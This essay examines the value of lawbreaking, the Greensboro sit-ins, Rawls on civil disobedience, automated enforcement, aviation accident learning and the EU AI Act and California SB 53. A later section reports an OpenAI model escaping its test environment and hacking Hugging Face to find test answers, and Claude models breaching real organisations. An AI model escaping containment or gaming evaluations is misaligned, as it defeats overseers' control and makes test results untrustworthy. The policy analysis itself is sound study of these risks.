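Custers notes that laws go out of date. Dutch legislators, for example, amend the average statute every five years. Other laws are unjust from the start, and the people who suffer most from them may have no say in changing them, as under apartheid in South Africa. They often have to break the rules before anyone will negotiate with them. Breaking the law can therefore alert legislators and judges to unfairness that the official procedures miss.

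People can break rules today because enforcement has gaps. Police forces have too few officers, prosecutors drop minor cases and judges make allowances. Technology closes these gaps in two ways. Surveillance detects every breach, and punishment can follow automatically, as with a speed camera. "Technoregulation" makes the breach physically impossible. A speed bump is a crude example, and software that stops drones from flying near airports is a stricter one.

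Custers imagines a speed camera catching a driver who is rushing to hospital with his wife in labour. A court can cancel the fine. If the car had been unable to exceed the limit, there would have been no offence, and no judge would have considered whether the rule was fair in such a case. With technoregulation, a company may also set the rule without any debate in a legislature. Custers concludes that a legal system with perfect enforcement would become rigid, drift away from what people consider fair, and lose their support.

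He proposes giving police officers and judges discretion over enforcement. They would enforce the rules by default and explain any exceptions, and software could record the exceptions to keep them consistent. He does not propose a right to break the law, which he regards as a contradiction in terms.

### The comparison with evolution

Custers supports his argument by comparing legal change to biological evolution. Mutation makes the members of a species differ, natural selection favours the ones that suit their environment, and species with more genetic variety survive better. In law, breaches and lenient enforcement take the place of mutation. Selection happens when legislators or courts abandon a rule that no longer fits. He gives the example of blasphemy, which many Western countries stopped prosecuting in the 1970s and 1980s and have since legalised.

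Lawbreaking resembles mutation only loosely. A mutation changes what a parent passes on to its offspring, whereas an offence leaves the statute unchanged until people with power, who have their own interests, decide to change it. Custers warns that evolution favours whatever fits, which need not be better, and that most deviations do no good. This caveat damages his comparison more than he acknowledges. Racial segregation suited the people who controlled the legislatures of the American South, and it survived for generations. The blasphemy example is also weak, because prosecutors may have stopped bringing cases only after public opinion had changed.

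Custers also compares a single legal system to a whole species. A species survives a change in conditions because some of its many members happen to suit the new conditions. The nearest equivalent in law is a large number of countries and states with different rules. One can try a new rule while others watch the results, and nobody has to break the law. Legislatures can also permit temporary trials. Lawbreaking is therefore one source of variation among several, and it matters most to people who cannot use the lawful ones.

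A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on the biology, is that breaches show how strongly people object to a rule and what happens when they do the forbidden thing. In *The Value of Breaking the Law*, Schneier (2013) quotes an essay's question about how voters could have decided to legalise marijuana if nobody had ever used it. Another example in the essay is Minnesota, which legalised same-sex marriage in 2013 although its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If the police had caught every offender, few voters would have known a same-sex couple.

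### The lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960

On Monday 1 February 1960, four students from a Black college in Greensboro, North Carolina, went into the local branch of Woolworth's, a discount department store chain. The store sold goods to everyone, but only white customers could sit at its lunch counter. According to Alston, in *Greensboro Sit-Ins at Woolworth's, February-July 1960*, the students bought some small items, kept the receipts, sat down at the counter and asked for service. When the staff refused, the students showed their receipts and asked why their money was good everywhere else in the store. The manager told the staff to ignore them, and they stayed into the evening. By Wednesday students were filling 63 of the 65 seats, and by Friday more than 300 people were protesting in the city.

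It isn't obvious that the four students had broken any law. The state's attorney general declared that no law stopped a business from serving Black and white customers together, and that none forced it to serve people it did not want. The students were defying a company's rule, and the most likely charge against them was trespass, if they refused an order to leave. The first people the Greensboro police arrested were three white men who had been intimidating the protesters, and they charged one of the men with setting fire to a Black man's coat. Police elsewhere treated the protesters more harshly. By the end of March the sit-ins had spread to 55 cities in 13 states, and that spring several thousand people went to jail on charges such as trespass and disorderly conduct.

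The Greensboro students paused their protests in late February while a committee led by a city councillor looked for a compromise. Local business owners preferred to leave things as they were, so the protests resumed on 1 April, with as many as 1,200 students on the picket lines. That month the Woolworth's store manager learned that the company's regional office wanted the lunch counter integrated and had left the date to him. On 25 July the counter served three of the store's own Black employees. By then the demonstrations had cost the company up to $200,000.

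The sit-ins had much less success in the Supreme Court. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, but under the "state action" doctrine it binds only governments, and Woolworth's was a private business. Many civil rights lawyers were at first sceptical about the protests for this reason, according to an essay in *HA Journal Volume VII*. The students had not been looking for a court ruling. They feared losing control of their protest to the lawyers, according to *The Sit-ins and the Failed State Action Revolution* (Schmidt, 2008). But after the arrests, lawyers from the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, wanted to appeal against the convictions and create test cases.

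The Court overturned one conviction after another on narrow grounds, such as evidence that a city had an official policy of segregation. It never decided whether the Constitution entitled Black customers to service. In *Bell v. Maryland*, in 1964, a majority of the justices were ready to rule that it did not, but Justice William Brennan manoeuvred to get another narrow decision instead. The state action doctrine survived the movement with modest changes (Schmidt, 2009, *The Sit-Ins and the State Action Doctrine*).

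Legislatures changed the law instead. Hundreds of cities and many states passed statutes on equal access, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in nearly all businesses that serve the public. Later that year, in *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill*, the Court held that the Act also ended pending prosecutions of peaceful sit-in protesters. Schmidt thinks the justices held back from a constitutional ruling largely because they would not tolerate civil disobedience, especially once the movement's tactics became more confrontational. If so, disobedience helped persuade Congress but made the justices less willing to act.

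Of the two technologies that worry Custers, surveillance would have changed little about the sit-ins, because the students wanted to be seen and arrests brought them publicity. The other, such as a door that opened only for white customers, would have prevented the protest altogether. Surveillance alone could have stopped people who smoked marijuana at home, or gay couples in Minnesota, from breaking the law. The case for leaving gaps in detection therefore rests mainly on private conduct. Public protesters need to be physically able to disobey, and to face penalties they can bear.

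### Rawls on civil disobedience

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of when civil disobedience is justified in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious political act against the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters may break a different law from the one they object to, for example by trespassing to protest against segregation. They stay within what Rawls calls the limits of "fidelity to law" by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. Militants, by contrast, reject the legal order and may try to escape punishment. Civil disobedience also differs from bringing a test case, because the protesters are prepared to continue even if the courts rule against them.

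Rawls sets three conditions for justified civil disobedience. The injustice should be serious and clear, preferably a denial of equal basic liberties or fair opportunity. Tax laws are normally a poor target because it is hard to show which side is right. The protesters should already have tried ordinary politics in good faith, without success. And if many groups have equally strong grounds for disobedience, they should coordinate, because too much of it at once could damage respect for the constitution and distort each group's appeal.

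The injustice at the Greensboro counter was plain to see, and Black residents had already tried ordinary politics. They had asked for integrated swimming pools and golf courses in the 1950s. The city had also announced that it would comply with the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, but its schools did not integrate until the 1970s. Rawls's third condition may have been the hardest for the wider movement to meet, if Schmidt is right about why the justices lost patience.

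Rawls also claims that civil disobedience is one of the "stabilizing devices" of a constitution, like free elections and independent courts. In his view, a minority that submits to injustice earns the majority's contempt and the injustice continues, while forceful resistance breaks the ties of community. Open, peaceful disobedience warns the majority that the minority will not tolerate the injustice forever, and appeals to principles that both sides accept, so it can discourage injustices and help correct those that occur. This is a version of the steering aim, since Rawls assumes that even a good constitution will sometimes fail and asks how citizens can get the failures corrected.

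Rawls's theory covers only "nearly just" societies. Simmons (2010), in *Disobedience and Its Objects*, takes this to mean constitutional democracies that are mostly well ordered but contain some serious injustices. Mississippi in 1960, where officials kept most Black citizens from voting, probably did not come close to this. But Rawls allows that an appeal may work when the rest of society can identify and isolate the wrongdoers. The sit-ins fit that description fairly well, because the protesters were appealing to the country as a whole rather than to the local white majority.

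Rawls may also overestimate the role of conscience. Greensboro's business owners showed little sign of it during negotiations, and Woolworth's desegregated its lunch counter after months of lost sales. The appeal to justice probably had more influence in Congress.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Rawls wanted protesters to avoid violence because it interferes with their appeal to the majority. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined whether nonviolent campaigns also succeed more often than violent ones. They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About two-thirds were violent. Nonviolent campaigns fully achieved their goals 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones.

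They attribute most of the difference to how many people take part. Far more people will join a boycott or a strike than a guerrilla army, and the average nonviolent campaign had about 150,000 more active members than the average violent one. When a movement draws people from every part of society, soldiers and officials are more likely to have friends and relatives in it, and to hesitate when ordered to crush it.

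Critics object that a movement may stay peaceful because the government is weak or hesitant, and such a government might have fallen anyway. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for differences such as the type of regime and whether it used violence against the campaign, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. The data may also omit peaceful movements that a government crushed before they reached 1,000 people or left much of a record.

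The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley argued in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that many campaigns labeled nonviolent included riots and stone-throwing, which would make the comparison with violent campaigns closer to one between unarmed and armed movements. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, though only 8% of violent ones had.

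All these campaigns sought new rulers or new borders, so 53% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a protest against a single law in a democracy will succeed. But the comparison is evidence against the common belief that protesters who renounce violence give up their best chance of winning.

### Harmful lawbreaking and unequal discretion

In the same years, segregationist officials in the South defied the Supreme Court's ruling on schools, and they too claimed to be upholding the Constitution. Schmidt thinks the justices' determination to condemn illegal behaviour on every side made it harder for them to excuse the protesters. Lax enforcement also protects people who break the law without a political or moral cause. When police ignore offences, a man who beats his wife benefits, as does a couple whose relationship is illegal.

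Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience can distinguish the students from the segregationists, who were fighting against equal liberty. The conditions do not cover someone who smokes marijuana at home, because that person acts in secret and addresses nobody. The argument for imperfect detection depends mostly on private lawbreaking of this kind, and people who break the law this way have to rely on the leniency of officials.

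Officials do not show mercy equally. New York's pedestrian stops showed large racial disparities, and police who can choose which marijuana smokers to arrest may not choose at random. Custers would leave these decisions with officers and judges, the people responsible for the present inequalities. Requiring them to record their reasons would help, because outsiders could then compare how they treated similar cases, but a court or an inspector would need the power to act on the comparison.

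### Would full enforcement repair bad laws?

Some writers conclude that the state should enforce every law against everyone, and that bad laws would then not last long. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer has argued that legislators would reconsider irrational drug laws if a senator's daughter were as likely as anyone else to be caught with drugs. The lawyer Steven Foster, who opposes perfect enforcement, sets out the same argument in Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*. If cameras caught every driver who went one mile an hour over the limit, voters would soon get the limit raised. On this view, lax enforcement keeps bad laws in place because people who can safely ignore a law have little reason to campaign against it.

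The legal scholar Richard Re (2016), in *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, doubts that this would happen. Most of the essay is a speech set in 2031 by a fictional programmer who helped build "the Watcher", a machine that reports the perpetrator of almost every crime. At first legislators let it look only for terrorism and the worst violent crimes. A week later, a gang of fraudsters flees abroad with thousands of people's savings, and legislators add all serious felonies. Then people accused of minor offences ask for its records to prove their innocence, and soon it reports nearly everything, posting most of its findings online within 72 hours.

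The programmer had expected the drug laws to collapse. Instead, the people with most reason to campaign for repeal are named on a public list of offenders and can't lobby effectively. Those with money or connections ask prosecutors for mercy rather than trying to change the law. The list alarms the public, which demands more punishment. As people begin to obey, the authorities can afford to punish the remaining offenders, and the movement for reform fades. Because detection now costs almost nothing, legislators create new offences, and some want to criminalise failing to brush one's teeth twice a day. Eventually the Supreme Court allows the Watcher to enforce only laws that serve a substantial purpose, and juries start acquitting people who are plainly guilty.

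The story is fiction and can't show what would happen in reality, but it suggests where the hopeful argument would fail. Full enforcement leads to repeal when offenders are numerous, respectable, and able to complain without shame. Speeding drivers fit this description, and a city that fined all of them would probably raise its limits. Gay men in Minnesota in 1960 were a small minority, and exposure would have ruined many of them. For laws that affect unpopular minorities, Custers's argument is stronger.

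### AI as an enforcer of law

Recent writers expect AI to issue instructions as well as detect offences. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett use the word "microdirective" for a command that software works out for one person in one situation. In their example, a driver with twelve years' experience gets a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m.

Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, in Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives*, see an early form of this in copyright law. Bots scan the internet for copied material and automatically send notices telling people to remove it or prove that they are not infringing copyright. They worry most that nobody will be able to challenge such systems. American defendants already struggle to examine breathalyser software, and courts have found serious flaws in it. Schneier and Penney would ban some of the surveillance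 that automated enforcement requires, and limit the rest to areas such as routine administration, where basic rights are not at stake.

Günther (2026) argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that rules tailored to each person also threaten solidarity. If everyone receives different instructions, people don't know what the state demands of their neighbours and can't imagine being in their position. The Greensboro students could recruit hundreds of others within a week because the same rule excluded all of them. Günther also fears that people who merely follow instructions will lose the ability to judge whether a rule is right. He does not object to all automation, and thinks it would be hard to argue against a car that won't start for a drunk driver.

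American constitutional law may offer little protection. Fallon argues in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, gives no protection against a technology that detects illegal conduct without revealing anything private and innocent. Fallon wants courts to protect a margin of lawbreaking for its own sake, because the law needs it to develop. Judges would then have to decide which offences deserved protection, and they probably could not do so without deciding which laws were bad.

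Custers wrote in 2023 that machines were still far from doing the work of judges. AI has improved greatly since then, which weakens this objection, but his central argument does not depend on it. A machine that applied existing law flawlessly, with every proper exception, could still enforce an unjust law, and fewer people would be able to show that it was unjust. The argument lacks evidence, since Custers and Günther reason from examples and analogies, and neither measures whether automated enforcement has slowed the reform of any law.

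### Rules for AI developers

An AI developer that breaks a safety rule is rarely in the same position as the Greensboro students. It can hire lobbyists, comment on draft rules and sue the regulator, so officials can learn of its objections without a breach. Its breach may also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, whereas the students mainly endangered themselves and cost a shop some sales. Rawls also requires civil disobedience to be public and to serve more than self-interest, so a company that secretly breaks a rule for profit doesn't meet his definition.

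People can still learn something when a company breaks the law, though usually about the company rather than the law. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, engineers and regulators learned about faults in the software and the remote assistance, but the incidents didn't show that drivers should be allowed to pass stopped school buses.

The argument for tolerance does apply when people dispute a rule's value and breaking the rule can do only limited harm. The zero-risk standard that Zhang finds in China's rules on generative AI may be one example. A regulator could let developers depart from such a rule if they said so in advance, explained why and took responsibility for the results. It could also approve small trials, or compare countries with different rules. These methods would produce the variation that Custers wants without letting companies decide privately which rules to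 follow.

None of this helps with a rule against an unrecoverable failure. Later generations could decide that Socrates had been right, but after such a failure there might be no later generations to reconsider the rule. Strictly enforcing a few such rules against a handful of companies would also do little of the damage that Custers fears, since everyone else could still disobey the rest of the law. Legislators might still get one of these rules wrong, so people need ways to contest it, such as lawsuits, elections and protest. Protests by AI companies' own staff mostly defy an employer and break no law, much as the first sit-in did.

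AI systems could also take away other people's ability to disobey the law. If people come to do most things through AI agents, and developers build those agents to refuse every unlawful request, the agents will work as technoregulation. In 1960 such an agent might have refused to help four students plan a sit-in because they could have been charged with trespass. No agent should help make a pathogen, whatever the user's cause. To build agents that would help with the sit-in but not the pathogen, developers would have to consider how much harm an act could do as well as whether it is legal.

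## Aviation accidents and the reporting laws for AI

Commercial aviation is the standard example of an industry that became safe by learning from its failures. The world's airlines had about 6.4 fatal accidents per million flights in 1970 and about 0.5 in 2019. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and his co-author Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a plane from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Airliners continued to crash throughout, but airlines, manufacturers and regulators used what they learned from crashes to prevent others. Legislators in Brussels and California have copied parts of aviation's system for learning from accidents into their AI laws.

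### How airlines learn from accidents

After a crash, investigators recover the wreckage and the flight recorders and try to establish the cause. Under international rules, their sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In 1974 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation so that it could freely criticise the department's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a given type, and an airline cannot legally fly a plane that doesn't comply.

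Airlines also need to learn from near misses. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it so that people do not have to admit mistakes to their regulator. It removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty.

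Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed about three years of existing records and found 85 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

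### Prevention before the first flight

Aircraft makers also have to meet standards close to the aim of eliminating risk before they can sell a plane. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight, and no single fault may cause it.

The number comes from a simple calculation. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that a plane has about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them:

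10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Even aviation's strictest standard therefore allows some risk. But the world's airlines fly somewhat less than 100 million hours a year, so a type of failure that barely met the standard would destroy a plane less than once a decade. How well the standard works depends on how completely engineers list the possible failures and how accurately they judge the severity of each.

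Lessons from accidents also become requirements for later planes. After the crash near Dulles, the FAA made airlines install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. In Wildavsky's terms, regulators used what they learned through resilience to improve anticipation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down by moving the horizontal tail. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

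Boeing expected pilots to recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond within seconds, so it rated the malfunction as less than catastrophic. The software therefore did not have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. Boeing later gave MCAS much more control over the tail without fully revisiting the rating. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the software.

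On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia repeatedly set off MCAS. The crew saved the plane by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. But their written report left out the most important details, and the airline flew the plane again the next morning with a different crew. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Investigators soon suspected the sensor and MCAS. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that made airlines add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December, FAA engineers estimated that without a fix, the flaw would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 planes. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

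If each of the 4,800 planes flew for about 40 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 12,800 plane-years. A few hundred planes flying for several months add up to only about 100 plane-years, so the estimate implied about a 1% chance that another would crash before the repair. But the engineers had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle a malfunction correctly. Investigators already knew of two crews that had faced a malfunction, one of which had crashed.

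On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The pilots had cut power to the tail motor, as the directive instructed, but the plane was going too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March. American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event and let the pilots overpower it.

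Prevention had failed before either crash, when Boeing and the FAA approved software that a single faulty sensor could activate. Investigators found the likely cause within days of the first crash, but correction then failed. The FAA could have grounded the fleet, but it chose a remedy that relied on pilots to catch the malfunction. Boeing had underestimated the danger because it, too, assumed that pilots would catch it.

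### The status of the AI laws

The EU's AI Act covers AI sold or used in the EU. It takes effect in stages, with the last main stage in August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

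| Provision | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| EU: banned practices | In force since February 2025, with two additions since 2 December 2026 | Elimination |
| EU: acceptable residual risk in high-risk systems | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 inside regulated products | Both |
| EU: incident reports on high-risk systems | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 | Steering |
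| EU: duties on the most capable models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Mostly steering |
| SB 53: published safety frameworks | In force | Mostly steering |
| SB 53: incident reports | In force, with the first public summary due from January 2027 | Steering |
| SB 53: whistleblower protection | In force | Steering |

The amended dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpone the EU's rules defining which AI systems are high-risk, but not its article on reporting incidents. Until those rules apply, the article probably doesn't require companies to file reports for any system.

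### Bans and acceptable risk in the EU

According to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans cover manipulation, exploitation, and forms of social control and surveillance that violate fundamental rights. For example, nobody may use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated matters.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments nicknamed the Digital Omnibus, made the two additions. They cover AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Even these bans allow some risk. The maker of a general-purpose image generator does not break the law every time a user gets round its filters, but it must have reasonable safeguards that prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood,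 and it must correct misuse that is discovered.

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must remove foreseeable risks by design as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it cannot remove until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion, and the provider makes the first judgement about its own product. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the phrase partly through the safety-law principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. That reading would be close to Becker's rule of stopping when further prevention costs more than the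 harm it averts.

The Omnibus postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on sale when the rules take effect will be largely exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Aviation has a similar weakness, since Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as a variation on a 1967 design. AI inside aircraft will stay mainly under aviation law, which the Commission must adapt to take account of the Act's requirements.

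Providers of the most capable models have looser duties. They must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", protect their models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents without undue delay, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

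So the EU bans social scoring, a wrong that society can recover from, but only requires companies to mitigate the risk of losing control of an AI, which society might not recover from. Becker's model, applied to the town facing a catastrophe, would reverse these priorities. A practical explanation for the EU's choice is that legislators can describe social scoring precisely and lose little by forbidding it. But nobody can yet say in advance which AI model would escape control, and a ban broad enough to be safe would cover many useful models.

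### Catastrophic risk in California

SB 53 focuses on the most serious harms. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Either 737 MAX crash would have exceeded the threshold for deaths. Harm that builds up through many small incidents doesn't count, however large the total.

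Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. But the law doesn't limit how much risk a company may accept in its framework. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while one that follows a lax framework would face none. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore relies on outsiders to read the frameworks and object.

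Employees may know more than their company publishes. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities or certain managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

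### Which incidents companies must report

Like aviation rules, the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require urgent reporting. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate and correct the fault, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger.

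Both laws mostly require reports after harm has happened. Under the EU law, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to an outcome such as death or serious injury, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. SB 53 has one category for near misses. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

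In a near miss in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover this incident. The break-in apparently injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) also describes how three of Anthropic's Claude models breached real organisations because a misconfiguration had left their test environments connected to the internet.

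Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI then asked the state to require monitoring for break-ins of this kind while models are being trained and tested. The company had opposed AI safety legislation there in 2024. In Europe, it filed a serious-incident report that the AI Act may not have required, according to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026). This is some evidence that companies will report near misses voluntarily, though the break-in was already widely known and OpenAI had little left to hide.

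Neither law gives developers protection comparable to what pilots get for reporting their mistakes, and neither ensures that competitors hear about an incident in useful detail. California keeps individual reports secret and will publish only anonymous, aggregated information once a year, while Article 73 doesn't require anything to be published. A company could therefore fix its own models while others ran into the same danger, as TWA's pilots did.

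No body investigates AI incidents as the NTSB investigates crashes. Under Article 73, the provider investigates itself, with the authorities overseeing the work.

### Enforcement so far

The EU has copied aviation's power to order corrections. In September 2026, after the break-ins, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California can only sue for penalties of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and negligible for the largest developers.

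The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending model providers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a recall under the Act.

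About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The rules for enforcing them began to apply only in August 2026, as a review published by the Council of the EU explains, although the penalties had formally been available for a year.

California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a case under SB 53. The first summary of incidents is not yet due, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports the state has received. The law also faces a political threat, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though, and in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treated SB 53 as a law that California was implementing.

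### Repairing a technology or deciding not to use it

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2023) criticises risk regulation, the approach on which such laws depend. She argues that it usually assumes people will adopt a technology and tries to fix it, when sometimes it would be better not to use it. She also argues that risk regulation deals poorly with harms that are hard to measure and can disguise political choices as technical ones.

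The 737 MAX illustrates her point about repair. After the first crash, the FAA concentrated on keeping the plane flying safely, and it grounded the fleet only after the second. Article 9 of the AI Act has the same bias toward repair. A provider of software that scores benefit claimants must reduce errors and discrimination to an acceptable level, but it doesn't have to show that software should be scoring claimants at all. The EU's bans are an exception, though they cover only a short list of practices. The 2026 additions to that list show that legislators can still decide a use is not worth repairing.

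Kaminski also objects that this kind of regulation lacks the feedback companies get when injured people sue them and win compensation. This is largely true of the AI laws. Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53's safety rules. The EU's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, but a member of the public harmed by the model cannot. People could still sue under other laws, as the families of crash victims do, but these provisions don't compensate them.

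Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, worry more about rigid rules. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to specify in advance what it may do. If a law forbade developers to use data on race, for example, a model could still discriminate by using postcodes, and the developer might find it harder to check for this. They would instead require companies to manage their own risks, with people supervising the AI through training, testing and use. They call this a leash because it allows the AI to move while somebody keeps hold of it. They accept fixed performance tests for narrow uses, such as AI that operates a car's brakes.

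SB 53 comes close to what they want, and their argument is strong for harms that regulators cannot yet describe. But one of their examples shows how a leash can fail. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The car's human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone.

Companies can fail as supervisors too, as Boeing did when its employees accepted a design that depended on one sensor. A fixed rule against letting a single sensor control the tail would probably have prevented both crashes. When regulators know how a catastrophe could happen, they should write a fixed rule and have someone outside the company check compliance. Coglianese and Crum's approach is better suited to the many uses of AI where people could recover from a mistake.

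### Where the comparison with aviation fails

An airliner's design changes slowly, and its maker needs approval for important changes. Indonesia took a year to publish its final report on the Lion Air crash, but the lessons still applied because airlines would fly the 737 MAX for decades. AI developers may replace a model within months, and a routine update can introduce a new danger, as Waymo's August release did around school buses. Investigators who took a year would often be explaining the failure of a model that nobody used any more.

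The causes of AI failures are also harder to trace. Engineers wrote MCAS, so they could read its instructions and see why a bad sensor reading pushed the nose down. A large AI model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, and engineers often cannot say which of them produced a particular act. They may train the model to stop doing it in the cases they test but leave the underlying tendency in place.

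AI investigators have one advantage over plane crash investigators, who cannot repeat a crash, because they can run an exact copy of the model thousands of times under the same conditions. To do this, they need the developer to have kept the model version, its inputs and a record of what it did.

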